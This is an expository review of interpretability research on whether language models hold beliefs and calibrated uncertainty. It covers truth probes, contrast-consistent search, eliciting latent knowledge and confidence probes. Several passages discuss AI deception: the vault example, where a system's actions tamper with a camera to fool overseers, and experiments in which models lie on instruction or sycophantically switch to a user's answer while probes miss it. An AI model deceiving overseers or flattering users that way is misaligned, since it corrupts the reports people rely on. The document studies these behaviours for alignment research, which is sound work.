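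Language models seem to leave information where it appeared in a story and retrieve it only when a question calls for it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, then asked what one of them believed a container held. They took a second story, with different drinks and the characters in the opposite order, and copied activations from the end of its prompt to the end of the first. Copying activations in the last layers changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", the correct answer to the second story. Copying them in the middle layers changed it to "beer", which was correct for neither story. The middle-layer activations held an address, something like "the first drink mentioned", which the model used to look up the first drink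 in the original story. The researchers call this a lookback, and suggest that it suits a model that can't predict what it will be asked.

The blog post *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) tested whether Qwen3-8B tracks a user's beliefs during a conversation. A simulated user hinted at believing a claim, disbelieving it or being unsure, and then changed the subject for several turns. At the end, a probe identified the user's attitude 81.7 per cent of the time. When the author blocked attention from the final token to the user's original message and retrained the probe, accuracy fell to between 38 and 40 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. A second probe, for whether the claim was true, stayed above 80 per cent, presumably because that information came from the model's training. The post notes that blocking attention cuts off many pathways at once, and that the result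 doesn't prove the model has no lasting estimate of the user's attitude.

A system that recalculates its estimate from the full record can track a posterior as well as one that updates a running estimate. Two camera reports of "open" multiply the robot's odds by 9 whether it processes them one at a time or together. The two methods differ when the record changes. If someone deletes the reports, the filter keeps its running estimate, but a model that depends on rereading them loses its estimate. If someone reveals that the first report came from a broken camera, the model can recalculate without it, but a filter that has kept only its current probability has no record of how much that report contributed.

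Probe results also depend on which token and layer researchers examine. A filter has an estimate at every moment, but a language model may compute one only when a question calls for it, at the last token and in the later layers. A probe's failure to find an estimate halfway through a text is therefore weak evidence that the model has no belief.

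## What truth probes and latent-knowledge methods read

For ordinary statements like "The city of Paris is in France", nobody can compute the correct posterior, so researchers usually compare a probe's readouts with truth labels. But as Herrmann and Levinstein warned, a probe can score well against these labels by detecting something other than truth. So we need to know what a readout of 0.95 is supposed to be the probability of before we ask whether it is calibrated.

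### The latent-knowledge problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave this problem its best-known form. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the start of a camera recording and a proposed series of actions, and computes what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions produce a good video even though the diamond is missing, for example because a thief has tampered with the camera.

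A predictor that forecasts such a video correctly must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues suppose that it uses a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities that link each variable to the ones it depends on. Given the start of the video and the actions, the predictor computes a posterior over the other variables, including whether the diamond is still there. They expect a real system to be messier. In this example, though, the predictor has a belief in the engineer's sense by assumption, and the only problem is reading it.

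*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes training a *reporter*, an extra component that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. The training questions have to come from situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. At least two quite different reporters would fit those answers perfectly.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's posterior into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator checks those variables for the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions, and predicts what a person who saw them would conclude. Wherever people can tell what happened, the two give the same answers, so training does not favour the translator. If the people who wrote the answers made mistakes, training would favour the simulator, because it reproduces them.

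Suppose 1,000 videos appear to show the diamond in place, but it is gone in 10 of them. A person who knew this rate but couldn't spot the fakes would give each video a 0.99 probability that the diamond is there, and so would the human simulator. The direct translator would give nearly 1 to 990 videos and nearly 0 to the other 10. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated because, in the terms of estimation theory, they are posteriors for the same proposition, but they use different evidence. A Brier score would favour the translator (close to 0, against 0.0099), but computing it requires knowing which 10 videos are fake. Once the system starts choosing actions that make the video look good, fakes may become much more common, which would make the simulator's 0.99 far too high.

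Checking that the reporter's answers depend on the predictor's state wouldn't solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding this dependence and gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to sample its answers from the human simulator's posterior. In the example above, that reporter would answer "gone" for about 10 of the 1,000 videos, chosen effectively at random.

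### Supervised truth probes

Researchers who train a probe on labeled statements face the same difficulty, since they too can only supply answers they know. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives an example of how tracking the truth could help a model predict text. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to go on to say that this is an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to turn to the other planets.

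They collected 6,084 statements on six topics. For most topics, they took true statements from a table of facts, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, such as 34. They recorded a model's activations for each statement and trained a small neural network on the activations from five topics to tell true statements from false ones. Then they tested it on the sixth, so the network couldn't succeed just by learning what true statements about that topic look like.

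At each model's best layer, the classifier's average accuracy was 71 per cent for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent for Llama 2 7B. Accuracy varied a good deal by topic. At OPT's best layer, it was 81 per cent for cities and 61 per cent for animals. The same kind of classifier scored only 54 per cent on activations from BERT, an older language model, so the wording alone did not reveal which statements were true. Prompting OPT with a few labeled examples was no more accurate than the BERT classifier. Azaria and Mitchell also considered using the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence, but this depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are.

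*LUMOS* (2026) still applies the method to multiple-choice questions, scoring each of the four options and choosing the highest. Like AUROC, this tests only the ranking of the readouts.

Marks and Tegmark later gave evidence that a linear probe is enough to separate true statements from false ones. According to Poulis and colleagues, they probed activations that they had found to influence the model's output, and their truth directions carried over to new topics and sentence structures. Marks and Tegmark also favoured the mass-mean probe. But false statements made by swapping rows in a table pair a name with a property that belongs to something else. A probe could therefore separate them from true ones by detecting whether the name and property go together, without detecting what the sentence asserts about them, and none of these tests rules this out.

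### Searching without labels

If labels are the problem, a probe might work without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed looking for truth by its logical properties. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions without answers and has four steps.

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No": "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
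2. Run both texts through the language model and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, and choose its weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the questions.

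loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Here p(yes) is the probe's readout for the text that ends in "Yes", and p(no) is its readout for the text that ends in "No". The first term is zero when the two readouts sum to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always returned 0.5 would also make the first term zero, so the second term penalises the probe when neither readout is near 0.

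On average over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Answers read from the models' output probabilities, adjusted for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a supervised probe was right 83.7 per cent of the time. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the model to answer wrongly too. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on that model stayed about the same, going from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. So for UnifiedQA, CCS was reading something that the misleading examples had not changed.

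CCS's readouts can't be the model's credences, because training pushes every readout towards 0 or 1, however unsure the model is. Suppose the model is 60 per cent confident that the answer is yes. Readouts of 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy the first term of the loss exactly but incur a loss of 0.4² = 0.16 from the second, while readouts of 0.99 and 0.01 incur only 0.0001. At best, CCS can show which answer the model favours. It can't do that alone, because swapping "yes" and "no" throughout leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy, though they describe a possible way to choose without labels.

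### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods on statements negated with "not". They trained probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on the activations of LLaMA 30B. The probes were more than 80 per cent accurate on statements like those in training, but only about 40 to 60 per cent accurate on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", where guessing would give 50. Adding negated statements about companies to the training set didn't fix the probes' performance on negated scientific facts.

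CCS did no better on these data. Its loss was close to zero, so when it read a statement and its negation, one readout was near 1 and the other near 0. Yet its accuracy was only between 50 and 57 per cent. The probe had found a feature that flips under negation, as truth does, but is almost unrelated to whether a statement is true.

A supervised probe that detected only whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together would give a statement and its negation the same score. If it were right about 80 per cent of plain statements, it would be right about only 20 per cent of their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann's results fall between that failure and success, which suggests that their probes detected a mixture of word association and truth. Poulis and colleagues found a nearly pure case of word association in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France"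 and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes separated true from false plain sentences almost perfectly, but their AUROC on the negated sentences was near 0, which means they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones.

In the middle layers of the same model, the reversal disappeared. Poulis and colleagues divided the part of the activations related to truth into a direction that flips when a sentence contains "not" and one that doesn't. The direction that flips had the larger share in layer 7 (about 0.38, against 0.1), the two were equal at layer 12, and the one that doesn't flip dominated by the middle of the network. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had earlier described truth as occupying a plane spanned by these two directions, but they looked only at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues think the model is halfway through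 a computation at that layer.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute probe failures to the language models rather than to the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for the 70-billion-parameter version, and all six for the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter version. Success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, so some of these passes may be narrow, but the trend supports their view that weaker models lack a consistent representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, where Poulis and colleagues found no reversal, so a difference between models explains the LLaMA 30B failures better than layer choice does.

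Bao and colleagues also tested whether the probe itself might create the truth direction. They replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained probes on its activations as before. These probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. So training a language model puts something into its activations that separates true statements from false ones.

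### Other features that fit

The low loss and near-chance accuracy of CCS on negated statements reflect a general weakness in its loss function. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any way of sorting questions into two groups, even by whether they have an even number of letters, some probe has a perfect CCS loss and returns exactly that sorting. This probe sets p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, where h is 1 for questions in the first group and 0 for the rest. The two readouts always sum to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

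The theorem shows only that such probes exist. Whether training finds one depends on which features stand out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with prompts that each contained a film review and a question about whether it was positive. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. In many runs, CCS learned to distinguish the two groups of prompts with 100 per cent accuracy. Two standard clustering methods learned the same distinction. None of the three methods did better than chance at classifying the reviews.

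Unlike the word "Shed", people's opinions appear in many real sets of questions. In another experiment, the prompt said that Alice was an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random to be positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might have detected only whether the proposed answer at the end of the prompt repeated the word in Alice's opinion.

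A third experiment avoided this by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to name the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, but on new texts about companies, nearly half gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. Those probes were mostly right about other topics.

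Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a longer list of logical requirements could rule out such features, because a person's opinions may satisfy most of the same requirements as the truth. Burns had suggested that only a few features of a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people are useful to a model trained on the internet. Their reply seems right, and it supports Herrmann and Levinstein's view that coherence is a weak standard on its own.

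Supervised probes are less likely to pick up irrelevant features, such as a mention of bananas, because a label like "positive" doesn't depend on them. But labels rule out only the features that don't match them somewhere in the training set, which leaves at least five plausible features.

| What the readout might track | A case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| Whether most people believe the statement | "We use only 10 per cent of our brains" is popular and false |
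| Whether people are likely to write it | "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but few people would write it |
| Whether the character the model is voicing holds it | Alice's answers about companies |
| Whether the model is about to assert it | A model that imitates the wrong answers in its prompt |
| Whether a person with the same evidence would accept it | The diamond in a video from a camera someone has tampered with |

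Suppose popular belief and truth agree on 98 per cent of a training set. A probe that read popular belief perfectly would score 98 per cent and be wrong about every remaining statement. A larger test set of the same kind wouldn't show that the probe was reading popular belief rather than truth. Researchers would need many statements on which the two disagree and whose truth they already knew.

Every row describes a real hidden quantity that a language model might do well to estimate. A model's estimate of what Alice thinks could track the evidence, have uncertainty that matches its error rate, and update correctly. It would then be an excellent posterior by the engineers' standards, but it would be a belief about Alice. If researchers compared it with the truth about companies, it would look badly overconfident, and they might conclude that the model had a poor belief about companies without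 having measured that belief.

### The model's belief and the character's

To separate the two, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). In the addition task, Alice's answer to 12 + 34 is 46, while Bob's is 56 because he adds one to the first digit of every sum. They used twelve such tasks and eight base models.

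The researchers trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's output coincide, so a probe might have learned to track either. On prompts with Bob, where the two differ, a probe that tracked the model's upcoming output would follow Bob's mistakes. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent when the questions with Bob were also harder than any in the probe's training. In later layers, probes sometimes tracked the output instead.

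So in these models, a probe at the right layer can read something closer to the model's own estimate than to the character's. The experimental design favoured this result, though. Training rewarded the correct answer whenever Alice's name appeared, which reinforced each model's computation of it. Most of the experiments also used a fine-tuning method that makes only small changes to the weights. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, most of the probing methods recovered somewhat less.

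CCS does worse in this setting when it is trained on more data. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained only on easy prompts with Alice, but 15 per cent when trained on all the prompts, including those with Bob. This is roughly what we would expect from Farquhar and colleagues' argument, because a second character adds another feature that the method can find.

Recent methods often replace the linear probe with something that answers in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two methods that train a separate decoder to interpret activations, and proposes training a second persona inside the model, with access to the model's internal states. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered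 the word both by prompting and by examining activations, and could confirm the result because they had chosen the word. A decoder that answers in words is also a reporter in Christiano and colleagues' sense, so if its training answers come from people, it may learn what people would conclude.

### Transfer across subjects, wording and models

By 2026, the evidence favoured a shared truth direction for plain statements of fact in capable models, but not for statements that take several steps to check or for models under pressure to say something false. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues give the best evidence on both sides in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one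 kind worked well on the others.

That is hard to explain by popularity or word association alone, since the probe has to treat a fact about Frodo and a step of logic alike. Bao and colleagues report similar transfer from simple statements to "and" and "or" combinations and to question answering. Other researchers had found that truth directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, which seemed to rule out a shared direction. Ying and colleagues attribute this finding to the way similarity was measured. The activations they studied have 8,192 entries but vary along fewer than 100 directions, and a probe's weights along the other directions are mostly noise. When they gave more weight to the directions in which activations vary, the similarity between two probes predicted how well one would work on the other's data with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary angle.

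Probes transfer poorly when a model has to work out the answer. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, but a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained the information, in a direction that the first probe didn't use. Probes did poorly on arithmetic with three operations, even after training on problems with one or two. The four models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

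Truth probes can also be sensitive to how a prompt is worded. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained without the question lost accuracy in some layers. The truth directions for simple facts also became almost perpendicular to those found without the question, but this means little by itself because they measured the ordinary Euclidean angle.

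All these tests apply a probe to statements unlike those it was trained on, so a failure could come from the probe rather than the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, removed this possibility by training new probes on the altered text. They added typing errors, negated sentences, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. Across ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like what the models had seen in training. This happened even for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Larger models were no more robust to these changes, and may have been less robust.

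Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow. The effects of typing errors are weak evidence for this, because a sensible reader should also be less sure of what a garbled sentence claims, much as a filter gives less weight to a noisy measurement. The effects of changing word order and of translation are better evidence. A model that knows a fact should recognise it in French, unless the automatic translation is poor.

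Ying and colleagues' probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the prompt began with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and the researchers counted true statements as lies because those statements went against the user's request. The score fits neither a probe that read plain truth, which would have scored near 0, nor one that read obedience to the instruction, which would have scored near 1. Ying and colleagues cite work by Long and colleagues in which models were explicitly ordered to deceive and the probes' readings followed the answer the models were told to give. Together these results suggest that Mallen and colleagues' success with Bob doesn't extend to every character a model can voice.

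Ying and colleagues could still train one probe to do well on every kind of statement they tested, including lies, by giving it examples of each kind. They take this as proof that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training misses it. But they found five such directions, all perpendicular to one another, so there is no single truth direction. They also allow that a general direction may be just a combination of specific ones. If so, we could not predict how the probe will do on a new kind of statement from its success on the kinds in its training set. They warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new forms of deception.

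The other failure was on flattery. Ying and colleagues first asked the model a science question to establish its answer, then asked again with a note that the user had, say, a PhD in mathematics and believed the answer was A. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary truths hardly detected these lies, and they did worse on models trained for chat than on the same models before that training (0.62 versus 0.74 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama). Ying and colleagues think chat training moves the representation of flattery away from that of other falsehoods.

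The model may instead have changed its mind. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that anything in a prompt can be evidence, and a mathematician's opinion is a reason to change one's answer to a mathematics question. If the model did raise its probability for A, its new answer was not a lie, and a probe that read its belief correctly should not have flagged it. To tell flattery from a change of mind, researchers would need to know how confident the model was without the note and how much weight an expert's opinion deserves.

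## Whether the model carries a calibrated uncertainty of its own

A filter stores a variance beside each estimate, but it's less clear whether a language model has anything similar. Well-calibrated readouts from a probe aren't enough to show that it does, since the calibration may come from the labels used to train the probe. Researchers also use "uncertainty" to mean at least three different things, so it helps to specify which one we mean.

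### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a program reads numbers drawn from a bell curve with an unknown mean and a standard deviation, or spread, of 100. The first 100 numbers average 500.

The next number could easily be 400 or 620, and more data won't change that. Statisticians call this spread aleatoric uncertainty. The program is also unsure of the mean, but much less so, because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, to 100/√100 = 10 after 100 numbers and about 3.2 after 1,000. Statisticians call this uncertainty about a parameter epistemic. After 100 numbers, the estimate is two typical errors above 480, so if asked whether the mean is above 480, the program should answer yes with a probability of about 0.98, which is its confidence that the answer is right.

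| | In a Kalman filter | After 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in the data | R, the noise variance | 100 |
| Uncertainty about a parameter | P, the variance of the estimate | 10 |
| Confidence that an answer is right | A probability computed from the mean and P | 0.98 that the mean is above 480 |

Confusing the first two would make the third wrong. If the program used 100 where it should use 10, it would give "the mean is above 480" a probability of only 0.58, which is the probability that the *next number* will be above 480.

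The first two also combine in every prediction. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, use the general rule

variance of the prediction = average variance of the data if the parameter were known + variance due to not knowing the parameter

The predicted variance is 100² + 10² = 10,100, so the predicted spread is about 100.5. A Kalman filter uses this variance, P + R, to judge its innovations. After 1,000 numbers the predicted spread should be about 100.05. Uncertainty about the mean has fallen by about two thirds, but the predicted spread has fallen by less than half of one per cent.

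### A language model reads random numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, ran almost exactly this set-up on real language models. They mainly used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model whose tokenizer has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. The prompt was a comma-separated list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. At each comma, the model's probabilities for the number tokens form a predicted distribution, which the researchers compared with the one the numbers were drawn from.

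After about 100 numbers, the two matched closely. The prediction was a smooth bell curve, even though a histogram of 100 such numbers would still look ragged. Sarfati and colleagues therefore suggest that the model is biased towards predicting bell curves. An earlier study, *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024), traced the same kind of learning in LLaMA-2 13B and found that accuracy typically stopped improving after about 200 numbers.

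Sarfati and colleagues then examined the activations. They varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, and the spread from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In layer 14, the activations for different means lay along a smooth curve, and those for different spreads lay along another, roughly at right angles to the first. Such curves are simple examples of manifolds. They found similar curves in other Llama models and in two other model families.

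Both curves bend, which limits what a single linear probe can do. A set of nine probes, one for each mean, identified the right mean 87 per cent of the time in the first layer and 99 per cent in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means, and its accuracy fell as the pairs got further away. Reading the mean along the whole curve therefore took several probes, each covering a short stretch. The probes' weights changed smoothly along the curve, so the researchers could estimate the weights for 350 from those for 300 and 400.

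The bend also affected Sarfati and colleagues' edits to the activations. They moved activations for a mean of 300 halfway towards those for 700 in a straight line. This shifted the centre of the prediction to about 500, as intended, but made the prediction much too wide. Moving the activations along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100. An engineer can overwrite a Kalman filter's mean without changing its variance, but in Llama the straight-line edit to the mean also changed the spread.

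In the most interesting experiment, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700. Llama's predicted mean quickly settled near 700, but its predicted spread widened after the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to 100.

Sarfati and colleagues compared this with a Bayesian observer who assumes that all the numbers come from a single bell curve, and so averages old and new numbers together. Even 300 numbers after the switch, the observer would predict a mean of only about 392, with a spread of about 196. Llama adapted much faster, which is better here because the observer is ideal only if the mean never changes. When the sequence kept alternating between means of 300 and 700, Llama responded faster to the later switches than to the early ones, as though it had learned that the mean would keep switching.

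### Looking for uncertainty about the mean

Llama's wider prediction after the switch may show that it was unsure of the mean. Sarfati and colleagues take the widening to reflect uncertainty about what the data represent, and this is consistent with how an observer who thought means of 300 and 700 equally likely would predict, with a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. But they also cite earlier work in which language models seemed to predict numbers by building something like a smoothed histogram of the ones in the prompt. Such a histogram has no parameter to be unsure about, yet if it gave recent numbers more weight, it could also widen after a switch, for as long as it contained plenty of numbers from both before and after.

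The long stretch before the switch would be a better place to look, because uncertainty about the mean should fall there from 10 after 100 numbers to 3.2 by the end. Sarfati and colleagues did not try to decode this uncertainty. Their probes read the mean, and their second curve follows the spread of the predictions, which should stay near 100 throughout. They describe the activations as encoding the model's posterior over the parameters, but a posterior over the mean also has a width, and they did not show that anything in the activations corresponds to it.

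The curves might contain little more than the predictions. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted curves to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for ordered concepts such as the days of the week. Distances along these curves approximately matched the distances between the model's output distributions. The RRXOR experiment avoided this problem by comparing beliefs that gave the same forecast. To do the same here, a researcher would need prompts that lead to the same predicted distribution but contain different amounts of evidence about the mean.

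A test for uncertainty would have to vary the spread of the numbers as well as their count, because a model can keep track of its place in a text for many reasons unrelated to uncertainty. For example, 25 numbers with a spread of 50 leave an uncertainty of 10 about the mean, and so do 100 numbers with a spread of 100. A probe for uncertainty should give both prompts the same readout.

We could also look for this uncertainty in the model's behaviour. Jayasekera and colleagues describe an existing method in which the model extends the data it was given. Suppose Llama reads 100 numbers and then generates 1,000 more, with each new number drawn from its latest prediction and added to the prompt. A researcher repeats this many times from the same 100 numbers and averages each continuation. If Llama predicts like an observer who is unsure of the mean by 10, the averages should scatter by √(10² +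 3.2²), or about 10.5. If it has fixed on a single mean, they should scatter by only 3.2.

Jayasekera and colleagues propose a method that requires less computation. They add a few imagined questions to the prompt, with answers supplied by the model, and measure how much less uncertain its prediction becomes on average. This reduction is a lower limit on the uncertainty that more data could remove. In their experiments on synthetic data, the estimates behaved much as a Bayesian model's would. The method assumes that the order of the examples doesn't affect the prediction, but with language models it often does, so they shuffle the examples several times and average the predictions. They therefore measure the uncertainty of the averaged predictor, which a single run of the model need not have.

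Llama may have no such uncertainty because it doesn't need one. A Kalman filter needs P to calculate how much weight to give the next measurement, but a transformer could average all the numbers afresh at every comma. The 101st number would then get a weight of 1/101. A Kalman filter with P = 100 and R = 10,000 would give it the same weight, because its gain would be 100/10,100. The transformer would therefore make the right update without computing a variance.

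The target of 3.2 is based on the assumption that the mean stays fixed. Llama's quick response to the switch suggests that it gives recent numbers more weight. If it effectively averages the last 100 or so, its uncertainty about the mean should stay near 10 however long the list gets. So an uncertainty of 10 after 1,000 numbers wouldn't necessarily mean that the model was underconfident.

### Where a probe's calibration comes from

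For questions in ordinary language, researchers mostly study confidence that an answer is right. They collect the model's answers to many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a probe to predict the marks from the model's activations. The probe tends to be well calibrated on questions like those it was trained on, largely because of how it is fitted.

The usual training loss for one answer is −ln p if the answer is right and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong, where p is the probe's readout. This is a proper scoring rule, so the probe does best by returning the true frequency of right answers among activations like the one it receives. If the probe has a constant term and no penalty on its weights, the best fit satisfies

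Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 and Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) hᵢ = 0

where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and hᵢ is the activation. The first equation makes the average readout equal to the share of right answers in the training set, and it holds whatever the activations contain. Even if they were pure noise, a probe with enough training data would be calibrated, because it would return about that share every time.

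Keeling and Street raised a less extreme case, in which a model tags statements as true or false without recording how sure it is. Suppose the tags are right 90 per cent of the time for geography. A probe trained on geography will learn to return 0.9 for one tag and 0.1 for the other. The probe's readouts are calibrated, but nothing in the model corresponds to 0.9. That number came from the labels used to train the probe and is stored in the probe's weights.

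*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) gives figures that show how much the labels contribute. It compares two measures of four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large general-knowledge exam. One is the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer, and the other comes from a linear probe on the activations. The paper reports the expected calibration error, which sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. An error of 0.03 means that confidence is off by about 3 percentage points.

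| | Error of output probability | The same after rescaling | Error of probe | AUROC of output probability | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.093 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.196 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The rescaling used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the share of right answers observed at about that score, without reversing the order of any two scores. The output probabilities were far worse calibrated than the probes before rescaling, but better calibrated for all four models afterwards. So the probes' original advantage came from being fitted to labels, which the output probabilities were not until the rescaling.

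Rescaling can't explain the difference in AUROC for Qwen3-8B, because it leaves the ranking of answers essentially unchanged. The model's activations contained information about which answers were right that its output probabilities lacked. Those probabilities ranked answers worst, yet Qwen3-8B had the lowest calibration error of all after rescaling. A model can therefore have a very good calibration score even when its confidence is rather uninformative.

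In their main proposal, Dakhmouche and colleagues used Bayesian regression to predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's, separately for right and wrong answers, and derived a confidence score from the two fits. This method did only slightly better than the ordinary probe. Its posteriors are over the regression weights, so they describe the researchers' uncertainty about their own fit.

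Rescaling a readout is like tuning a filter's noise settings. An engineer can run a filter on recorded flights where the aircraft's true position is known, and adjust Q and R until the average NEES is right. The filter's variance is then trustworthy for similar flights. In both cases someone who knows the truth supplies the information about errors, and the correction may fail when conditions change. But a tuned filter uses its new variance to compute the gain, while the language model never receives the rescaled number.

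A model's calibration can count as its own even if outside choices shaped it. An engineer chose the filter's noise covariances, Q and R, and training sets every weight in a language model. We need to know whether the activations contain graded confidence or only the probe does.

### Post-training and the output probabilities

All four models had gone through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. There is reason to expect this stage to harm the calibration of output probabilities. Suppose a model's evidence favours answer A with probability 0.7. In pre-training, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the next token, the model minimises its expected loss by giving A a probability of 0.7. If a later stage gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model answers A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected reward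 is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest when q = 1. Training with this reward therefore pushes the output towards certainty, even if some internal estimate stays at 0.7.

Dakhmouche and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B fit this explanation, since its output probabilities were poor but its activations were still informative. However, they did not test versions of the models from before post-training, so we can't tell how much of the error post-training caused. Llama-3.1-8B's output probabilities ranked its answers as well as a probe did, so its error was mostly in the scale of the probabilities.

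A direct test would be to fit a probe to the pre-trained version of a model and apply it, unchanged, to the post-trained version. If the readouts stayed calibrated while the output probabilities became overconfident, that would be good evidence of an internal estimate that post-training had not changed. If the readouts lost their calibration too, the result would be harder to interpret, because post-training can also move the direction the probe reads, as Ying and colleagues think it does for flattery.

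### Transfer to new subjects

The same approach works across subjects. Suppose the model with true-or-false tags is right 90 per cent of the time about geography but only 70 per cent about medicine. A probe trained on geography would still return 0.9 for statements about medicine, and so be overconfident by 20 points. If the activations instead recorded how sure the model was, on a scale common to both subjects, the probe's outputs would fall to about 0.7 on average without any training on medicine. We could then attribute the calibration to the model. The subjects must differ in difficulty, however, because if the model were right 90 per cent of the time about both, a probe reading only true-or-false tags would also appear calibrated on medicine.

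Good results on familiar data are easy to find. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) used linear probes to predict whether a model's verdict on another model's answer was right. On questions with objective answers from the same collection as the training data, the probes were better calibrated than every alternative for every model tested.

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on 19 kinds of features, from raw activations to summaries of the output probabilities, across seven sets of questions. On familiar questions, simple linear probes on raw activations or attention patterns were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labeled answers were enough to train a useful one. Their performance dropped clearly on other sets of questions, especially when the format also changed, for example from trivia to multiple choice. It dropped less for probes on more compressed features,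 such as the ten highest token probabilities.

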